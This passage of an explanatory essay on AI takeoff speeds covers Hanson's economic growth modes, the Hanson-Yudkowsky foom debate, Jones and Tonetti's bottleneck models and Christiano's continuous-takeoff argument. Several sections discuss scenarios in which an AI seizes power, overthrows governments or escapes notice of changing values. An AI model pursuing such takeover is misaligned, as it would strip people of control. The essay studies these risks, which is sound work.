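To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier changes did. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of about 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If growth that fast first became noticeable in 2041 and met no limits, the economy would grow more by 2047 than it had in the previous two million years.

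The precision of this estimate depends on which model Hanson used. He also fitted a simpler model that added four growth modes together, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for his preferred one. The simpler model gives the next mode a doubling time of between 0.05 years (under three weeks) and four years. Hanson then tested both models using only the data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so the economy shows no sign yet of approaching the 6.3-year rate.

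A smaller problem is that the conclusion of Hanson's popular article in IEEE Spectrum doesn't match its figures. Hanson put the industrial economy's doubling time at about 15 years and past speed-ups at between 60 and 250 times, and concluded that the economy would soon double every week to month. Those figures give a range of about three weeks to three months. This would still be extremely fast, but the "week" often quoted from Hanson depends on the shorter industrial doubling time in his earlier paper.

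### Can three cases support a forecast?

The most obvious objection is that three growth modes are too few to establish a rule. Brian Holtz argued in a LessWrong comment that human history has only two transitions, and that calling them "phase shifts" makes them sound like the product of a law. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model.

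Both are right, but Erdil's reply supports only the modest conclusion that the record gives us good reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent. The record is weak evidence of how fast the next growth mode would be, especially because the foraging figures rest on two very rough population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson was more careful in another version of the paper's abstract, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days.

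Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that the same history could show continuously accelerating growth instead of separate modes. Hanson tested one simple version of continuous acceleration and found that it fitted much worse than separate modes, with an average error of 10%. It also had output reaching infinity in 2004. A better version that allowed for the slower growth of recent decades might fit as well as separate modes do.

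Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to using the outside view when the causes change. He accepted it for problems like homework, where the new case has the same causes as the old ones. Otherwise he preferred the "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence is heavily one-sided. His example was Moore's law, the long-running trend of human engineers rapidly improving computer chips. If minds that thought a million times faster replaced those engineers, progress ought to speed up, even if nobody could say by how much. A graph of past progress can't rule this out, because all of that progress came from engineers with ordinary human brains.

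This is a strong argument against extending old trends past the arrival of superintelligence, but it does little to settle the disagreement with Hanson, who also expects growth to speed up enormously. Faster engineers could work for one project or for thousands, and Yudkowsky still had to show why they would all work for one. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted or tested on a range of past events.

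Yudkowsky later called the underlying problem "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, so he expects the gains to spread. Yudkowsky could compare it to the origin of life and expect a single winner. A third person could compare it to failed prophecies of a new world and expect nothing to happen. We can't tell from the historical record which comparison is best. To choose one, we would already need to know whether AI improvements would spread between competitors, which is the question we were using the comparison to answer.

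### Does progress come in lumps?

Hanson therefore also needs direct evidence about innovation. He calls progress "lumpy" when most of it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI progress is very lumpy, the team that makes a big enough advance could get far ahead of everyone else.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that most innovation comes in small steps. He recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work well, which smooths progress further. Using citations as a measure of research, he said that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the distribution has about the same shape in every academic field. The year before, Hanson had proposed testing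 whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated. He expected that they weren't.

The locomotives are better evidence than the citations. If citations have the same distribution in every field, they may not reflect real differences in lumpiness. Hanson himself noted that citations might show only how a paper ranks within its field, not how big an advance it made. Citations also leave out discoveries that companies keep secret. Some technologies also have thresholds, and a commenter gave the example of the atomic bomb, for which many separate improvements each produced no explosion until together they produced one equal to about 22,000 tonnes of TNT.

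Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying human games and quickly surpassed earlier programs that had studied them. He thought it showed that AI could make a sudden leap without reproducing all of humanity's knowledge, and even without improving its own design. Hanson answered that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the AI Impacts interview, he accepted that the AlphaGo work was a "lump", or a large single advance, but said it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

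Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson said in 2019 that he would be influenced by more examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He would also be influenced by evidence that human brains have an importantly different architecture from those of other primates, but he thinks the research on human uniqueness points to several modest changes in the brain that made language and culture possible.

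The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, proved useful for language, images and much else. It was a large single advance by the standards of AI research, which counts against Hanson's view that the choice of architecture rarely matters much. But Google published the design, and its competitors were soon using it. This shows that a big discovery needn't produce a single winner, though one example can't settle how later advances will spread, particularly now that companies publish less.

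### How could one project out-innovate the world?

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He was puzzled that Bostrom treated a local takeoff as likely but barely explained how one could happen. Bostrom imagined a project whose AI reaches a "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself and quickly surpasses the combined ability of all humanity. Hanson asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could do this while everyone else was also trying to innovate. He argued that if better software makes it easier to write better software, it should help people outside the project nearly as much as those inside.

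Hanson pointed out that if the project kept its improvements secret, others couldn't use them, but the project couldn't make money by selling them either. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because AI companies sell access to their models over the internet and can make money from an improvement without revealing how they made it. Rivals can still learn something by studying what a model does.

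Hanson's argument also depends on his view that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that people are good at them because evolution gave the brain a great many well-tuned modules. On this view, a system that could innovate well across the whole economy would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project could produce. He compared Bostrom's scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places.

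*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the products AI companies would sell. It responds to a report by Eric Drexler, who had argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translation, planning or software testing, often from different firms. None would need to be an all-purpose agent with its own goals. Hanson compared the fear of a few giant AIs to Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few firms running the whole economy. Economists have found that firms gain from doing some work themselves when it needs close coordination, but that smaller firms are otherwise usually more efficient. Hanson wrote that most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

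The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed, saying that the lesson of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is that one system trained to do a whole task usually beats one assembled from separate parts. He accepted that separate services would probably come first, but expected a single general agent to later outperform them at most tasks. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that much broader systems would need a lot more.

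Events since then have favoured Shah on this point. A single general-purpose model can now write code, translate, solve mathematical problems and analyse images, and companies often use it where they would once have built a separate program for each task. But this doesn't show that one project could have created all these abilities alone. Much of the knowledge in these models comes from text, code and pictures that millions of people made, and every large AI company can train on much of the same material. Hanson could therefore still be right that useful abilities depend on a huge number of small contributions, even though the evidence so far counts against his idea of separate modules.

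### What Hanson has revised

Hanson has never called foom impossible. In the 2019 interview he said it had some probability, but that Yudkowsky and others had overestimated it. He also observed that many people worried about AI had since distanced themselves from the idea.

Hanson's forecast of the speed has become less extreme. In 2008, he expected a transition of a few years at most, followed by an economy that doubled every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply from what its author calls the "Eliezer AI-risk camp", quotes his 2023 forecast of a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". He did not present the slower figure as a correction, but it is closer to what his growth-mode numbers imply.

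In the 2023 version, Hanson argued against a local takeoff. He wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve a wide range of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time, so a technology with all three features should be rarer still. He also thought it unlikely that owners who heavily tested and monitored a profitable AI would fail to notice radical changes in its values.

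This argument is weaker if the features tend to occur together. One reader pointed out that an AI able to improve itself might produce advances that were both sudden and broad. If so, multiplying the separate probabilities would make foom seem much less likely than it is. Secrecy is less tied to the other two, which is why much of Hanson's case depends on whether the leader's methods leak.

Hanson's recent posts give little indication of whether the rapid AI progress since 2023 has changed his mind about foom. Of a dozen posts he published between mid-September and late October 2026, nearly all concern culture, morality or aliens. The one with AI in its title, "Don't Other AIs", repeats a complaint he made in 2023, that people treat AIs as a hostile outside group partly out of prejudice.

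People who doubt foom can still have reasons to fear AI. A reader of a separate 2022 post by Hanson objected that people can worry about AI without expecting progress to be lumpy. Christiano, for example, doesn't expect lumpy progress but still worries that AI systems could seize power.

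## Why do growth economists expect bottlenecks to slow an explosion?

Growth economists have built Hanson's point about the tractor into models of the whole economy. They call essential tasks "weak links" when those tasks limit total output however cheap or plentiful the others become. If AI did nine tenths of all work for almost nothing, people would still have to do the last tenth, and total output would depend on how quickly they could do it.

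In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use seventy years of American data to try to estimate how much bottlenecks would slow an explosion. In their simulations, growth can explode once machines do every task, but it takes decades for machines to reach the last tasks.

"Explosion" here refers to economic output, not AI's abilities. Jones and Tonetti use the word for the most extreme case in Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. That date is only the point at which their equations stop describing a real economy.

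### How a few slow tasks hold back the rest

Whether a task becomes a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily producers can replace one input with another. Suppose one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others. The elasticity is 1 if producers respond by using 1% more of that task relative to the others, and below 1 if they use less than 1% more. When it is below 1, extra units of the cheaper task can't make up for a shortage of the others, just as a restaurant that could wash its dishes for free would still need cooks.

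Write Yᵢ for the output of each task and σ for the elasticity. When all tasks matter equally, total output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ). Suppose every task starts with a productivity of 1, so total output is also 1. AI then makes half the tasks infinitely productive. 1/Yᵢ falls to 0 for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others, so the average is 0.5 and output only doubles. The arithmetic is the same for a job with ten steps of an hour each. If nine of the steps become instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times faster.

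| Tasks made infinitely productive | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5, if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Almost all the gain comes from the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks adds nine times the original output, and automating the next 9% adds ninety times. If the elasticity were 1 or more, there would be no weak links, and a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite.

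Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they value at a third of output, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would still rise by only about 19%.

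These figures are low partly because the calculation assumes that everyone who loses their job stays idle. If the displaced office workers doubled the workforce for manual tasks, and did them as well as existing workers, the formula would give a large but one-off gain of nearly 50%. The calculation also leaves out any discoveries that unlimited cognitive work might produce. Jones and Tonetti add those later in their simulations.

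### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. The preferred average in a review of many such studies is 0.3, and the figures in two recent ones are between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace.

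They also point to computers, whose chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this result, because the price of computing would fall faster than its use grew. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains why cheap computing hasn't made people millions of times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. AI agents have begun to make some of those decisions too, so this bottleneck may not last.

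All of these estimates come from fairly small changes, and AI could be a very large one. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* examines a forecast in which the remote workforce grows a thousandfold. Output would rise 300-fold if the elasticity between remote work and other work were 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it were 0.5. The comment adds that an elasticity that looks high for small changes could fall very quickly as remote work became abundant and everything else scarce. The estimates could also be too low, if firms with nearly free cognitive work redesigned production to need less of whatever was scarce.

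### What changes when machines can do everything

Economists described the conditions for an explosion well before the current AI boom. As Jones and Tonetti recount, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that bottlenecks might limit the effect of automation. The paper also showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

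As long as people are essential, a shortage of people eventually limits the gains from adding machines. If machines can do every task, including building machines and doing research, that limit disappears. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output. Part of that output goes into building more machines and into research that makes each machine better.

If even 5% of tasks were left to people forever, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of spending.

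Newer models fall between these cases. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, even though the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because machines keep improving at whichever task is next in line. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So an economist who predicts slow growth because of bottlenecks also needs a reason to think that automating the last tasks will be slow.

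Two well-known estimates from 2024 addressed a much narrower question. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, combined evidence on which tasks AI could affect with estimates of the cost savings. He concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, Acemoglu's figure would leave the economy less than 1% more productive, and theirs about 7%. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they added up savings from tasks that economists in 2024 expected AI to affect. That method is sensible for assessing a new office tool but of little use for assessing an AI that can do research or run a company.

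### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti first asked how much of America's past productivity growth came from automation. Productivity growth is the growth in output that more workers and more machines don't explain. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when machines become cheaper than people.

When a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself produces no growth. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, ten years after the switch, the machine does the job for about 30% less than a worker.

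To measure how much automation mattered, they calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, but the other two thirds would have limited overall growth.

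Measuring this required an estimate of the share of tasks machines had taken over by each date, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In recent decades, machines have taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. In 2023 people did only about a fifth of the tasks but received 58% of the income, as you'd expect if their tasks were the scarce ones.

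The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation it estimates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They don't report how much growth would be lost in that case, but with so small a gap, freezing automation would remove little growth. The result also depends on the elasticity. At 0.1, freezing automation removes at least 57% of productivity growth, and at 0.5 it removes 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much the results vary. This will reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overstate how much work machines have taken over.

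The figure is also much lower in some industries. Freezing automation in 1987 removes about half of later productivity growth in retail and in software, and only 20% in computer manufacturing. The general conclusion that growth has depended on automating more kinds of work seems much more reliable than the 87% figure.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to their model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. The better machines take over more tasks, so output rises and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti ran the model once assuming that AI continues the pattern of the past, and once assuming that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

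| | AI continues the past | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person reaches infinity | Only with full automation, and not this century | Shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

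If AI continues the past trend of automation, incomes in 2060 would be only 13% higher than with steady growth. For about 75 years, incomes would be almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or always leave 3% of them to people. The two paths would diverge only as the economy nears the point where just that 3% remains. In an earlier version of the paper, discussed at a February seminar and summarized in Balsinde (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries.

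The numbers are still changing. The March draft had growth reaching 2.5%, or almost 10% in the faster simulation. Slides from a talk Jones gave in May show 2.6% and 13%. These revisions don't alter the basic result, but they are a reason not to rely much on a date such as 2060.

The simulations bear directly on Yudkowsky's keyhole argument against a moderate takeoff. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, that plays much the same role as his multiplication factor. Growth can explode if Φ is above 1. In rough form, it is

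Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate

In the first simulation, people improve by 0.5% a year, machines automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the economy grows at 3%. Φ is then just below the threshold of 1. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75% would reach the threshold, so we can't use the model to say with any confidence which side we're on. Even just below the threshold, growth would eventually climb to 19% a year, doubling the economy every four years, but getting there would take a very long time.

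In the second simulation, Φ is about 2, which by Yudkowsky's reasoning should produce a runaway process. It does, but the process takes about forty years because each turn of the feedback loop has to pass through the whole economy, including the tasks that people still do. A slow explosion therefore doesn't require feedback to balance almost perfectly against diminishing returns. This is a good answer to the keyhole argument for the economy, but a weaker one for an AI project whose feedback loop runs mostly inside its own data centres.

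### Would automation keep to its old pace?

Both simulations take their starting rate of automation from history. At 1.7% a year, machines would need about 41 years to take over half of the tasks people still do. At 4% a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti take from the computer industry, they would need about 17 years. Automation speeds up from there in the model, but someone who expects AI to do most remaining work within a decade will find even the "extreme" simulation cautious.

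Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that there is nothing specifically "AI" about the model, since an economist could have built it from the same parts ten years ago. He lists several things that it leaves out:

- New ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks.
- There is no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Progress has to raise national output first, and only then does more money flow into research of every kind.
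- The difficulty of finding new ideas stays the same, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.
- There are no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.
- A machine can only replace a worker at a task. It can't help that worker do the task better.

The points about bottlenecks and AI research seem the most serious. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, and those returns would attract inventors to them. The missing AI research loop matters even more for takeoff, because foom was always supposed to happen inside a project before the rest of the economy could react. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that bottlenecks can exist inside a project too, but Jones and Tonetti's data don't measure them.

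Digital workers change the model less than they seem to. An AI that does a task counts as a machine doing that task, so a digital worker able to do everything is the case of full automation, and the results depend on when that arrives. Coey concedes that suggesting additions to the model is far easier than building one that includes them, and he offers no growth forecast of his own.

A blogger who heard Jones speak expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. In a July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, the blogger argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what a system learned on one task began to carry over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show the effects of that change.

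The two sides disagree about how soon machines will be able to do particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon comfort a confused dementia patient through the night, rewire an old building, run a kindergarten class or negotiate a delicate business deal. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, with general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. The weak links would then be inputs such as energy rather than human labour. This is only a forecast, and most of it depends on robots that nobody has yet deployed widely. But with those dates, Jones and Tonetti's own model would produce very fast growth.

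Jones bases his case for slower change on earlier technologies. Electricity and computers took around fifty years to transform the economy. Driverless cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans was only one of their tasks, and automating it made the others more valuable.

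American growth hasn't sped up much with new technology either. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recounts from Jones's essay that income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, in which case AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

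This record is a good reason to expect delays between a demonstration and widespread use, but it is less useful for predicting AI that can learn new jobs by itself. Engineers had to adapt electric motors and computers to each new use, factory by factory. If an AI could do more of that adaptation, the delays would shrink. Jones allows for something like this. He calls the two simulations extremes, expects a mixture of them, and believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

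### AI could advance faster than the economy

Output is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output, values goods at market prices, so a technology that becomes extremely cheap can change daily life while adding little to the total. In Jones and Tonetti's own data, for example, the share of income that goes to computers has fallen. If regulation keeps housing, medicine and construction slow and expensive, they will dominate GDP however much AI advances.

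Economists know that GDP leaves out unpaid housework and most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. But an AI that transformed medicine, manufacturing and construction would eventually show up in GDP, because those industries would produce far more. So GDP is a reasonable measure of whether AI has transformed the economy, but a poor way to detect that a laboratory has built an AI capable of doing so.

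Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until an AI takes over, so slow growth in the simulations doesn't count against him. But weak links do make it harder to believe that a single project could outgrow the world economy, which is one version of a local takeoff. A project with brilliant software but no mines, power stations or chip factories would have to keep trading with the owners of these while it built its own. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids this by designing molecular machines that replace all of those suppliers at once. That would remove every weak link, but it is the part of his story with the least evidence behind it.

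However, an AI could do the economy great harm without replacing it. The classic illustration of a weak link is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle. The shuttle needed thousands of parts to work, so the failure of one kind was enough to destroy it. Jones concludes that weak links delay AI's benefits, which need almost every link to improve, but may bring its dangers forward. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had done much for growth.

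### Does training in economics mislead?

Some people who fear an AI takeover argue that the problem goes beyond any one economic model, because a good education in economics makes it harder to think about machines that could replace all human labour.

The critics first object to the words "labour" and "capital". Economists learn that capital is something people use, like a tractor, and that more of it usually makes workers more productive. An AI that could start a company, learn a new trade and operate robots would count as capital but behave like a worker. Human workers create new demand and find new things to do, so a larger population needn't make labour worthless. Manufactured goods get cheaper as firms make more of them. An AI worker would have both properties. More AI workers would find more useful things to do, which would justify making more of them and make them cheaper still. The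 critics conclude that the market would never settle at a stable price and quantity.

Their other main complaint is that economics courses concentrate on trade that benefits both sides. Someone much stronger than everyone else may do better by taking what they want. People who know the history of colonialism would immediately ask about the motives of a new and more capable group, but an economist who treats AI as capital may not think to ask.

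The point about stable prices is the weakest, because a market can balance supply and demand today and again tomorrow at a very different price, and growth economists study such processes. Electricity, chips and raw materials could also become scarce enough to slow the feedback. The broader charge that economists can't imagine full automation doesn't fit the growth literature either. Aghion, Jones and Jones analysed it in 2019, and Jones opens his 2026 essay by asking what would happen if machines could do everything a person can. Many scientists with no training in economics also doubt that such machines are coming soon, which suggests the main disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

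Economists' training may still affect which possibilities they examine. It is fair to criticize Acemoglu's estimate on this point, since it treated the next decade's AI as a tool that lowers the cost of particular tasks. The complaint about force also applies to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which competitive markets determine who gets what and nobody can steal a factory or overthrow a government. Because the model excludes takeovers, their absence from its results isn't evidence that they are unlikely.

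Jones, one of the economists most closely associated with the case for slow growth, treats that danger separately. In his May slides, he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people could keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves. Jones then estimates how much avoiding the risk would be worth. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending worked. Jones thinks $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify.

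## Why do some AI researchers expect a more gradual takeoff?

Growth economists expect bottlenecks in the wider economy to slow an explosion, while AI researchers who expect a gradual takeoff mostly start from how people build and adopt technology. These researchers reach different conclusions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the feedback-based training method behind ChatGPT, thinks AI will transform the world through continuous acceleration, without a sudden jump. The AI researcher François Chollet, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that self-improving AI would cause an explosion at all. People who expect a gradual takeoff can still be pessimistic, and by November 2026 Christiano was warning of a real risk that AI could take control within a year.

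### A weaker version comes first

The best-known case for a continuous takeoff is a blog post, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI will bring almost as much economic growth and military power.
3. Because it is so valuable, people will pay to build it and put it to use.
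4. An incredibly powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to money. If a project could raise enough to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, because investors would have made enormous profits in those six months. A small team could surprise everyone only by finding something valuable that all the other investors had missed.

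Forecasts of a "slow" takeoff can still involve rapid change. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but steep.

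Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He gave a fast takeoff roughly a one in three chance, but gave the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines only 10% to 20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo checked a general version of the test against history for AI Impacts. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found none since about 3000 BC. One case came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years just before. The case doesn't count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. A fast takeoff would therefore break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years, although people did all the thinking throughout that period.

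### Thresholds and missing ingredients

The second premise is the weakest, because a slightly worse AI might be far less powerful. This was Yudkowsky's main objection when he and Christiano discussed the post in September 2021. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't planes that flew 80% slower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led to AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's shape. He thought general intelligence might similarly depend on a missing ingredient.

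Christiano replied that individual projects make such leaps all the time, but rarely at the front of a well-funded field, where people have already taken the easy gains. In his view, AlphaGo leapt ahead of earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had entered a field led by individual programmers. Anyone trying to do the same with AI in general would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

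They also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows. Christiano argued that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees that were good at science or technology, so a simple change could produce large gains in those abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight. On Christiano's view, AI companies wouldn't leave such an easy gain unused, because they want useful products. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection hadn't favoured humans who could build nuclear reactors either. The brains that made hand axes could also build reactors, so he concluded that designs that generalise this widely must exist.

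Christiano's reply shows that the chimpanzee comparison is poor evidence about how suddenly AI products will improve. But companies can't use an improvement until they find it, and some discoveries may matter much more than others.

Christiano's best argument is that AI should overtake human researchers while it is improving about as fast as people can improve it, with its impact doubling perhaps once a year. AI's contribution to research starts out tiny but grows faster than the human contribution. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done so first.

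Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress well enough for this comparison. He also returned to his analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, which shows that a process can change direction abruptly but not that it must then be fast.

Christiano allowed one exception. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, and then one day become willing. So far, companies have done the opposite. Anthropic, for example, has reported handing over a growing share of its research to AI month by month.

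A continuous takeoff could still seem sudden to the people living through it. Christiano described doublings that take twelve months, then six, then three. If that pattern continued, the first three doublings would take 21 months and all later ones combined would take only three more.

The predictions Christiano and Yudkowsky made in 2021 give Christiano's view some support. OpenAI's coding model Codex was new, and Christiano thought it wasn't yet useful. He expected a series of slightly better coding assistants to speed up programming considerably before any catastrophe, which is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two, so the result is little evidence for or against his view.

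Christiano was less successful when he predicted that competitors would erode the chipmaker Nvidia's lead and that its shares would do worse than those of other AI-related companies. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, so even strong competition can take a long time to remove a lead. He and Yudkowsky later made a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they found few other predictions on which they clearly differed.

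### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2023, though his forecasts use different thresholds. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was a 15% chance that an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that by then Christiano thought there was a one in three chance, if nobody slowed down, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

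Christiano has also become more confident that AI progress will accelerate. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and published a statement, which Raj describes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano thought fully automated research might overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, and that six months of it could then produce more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. His forecast for full automation ranged from several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*.

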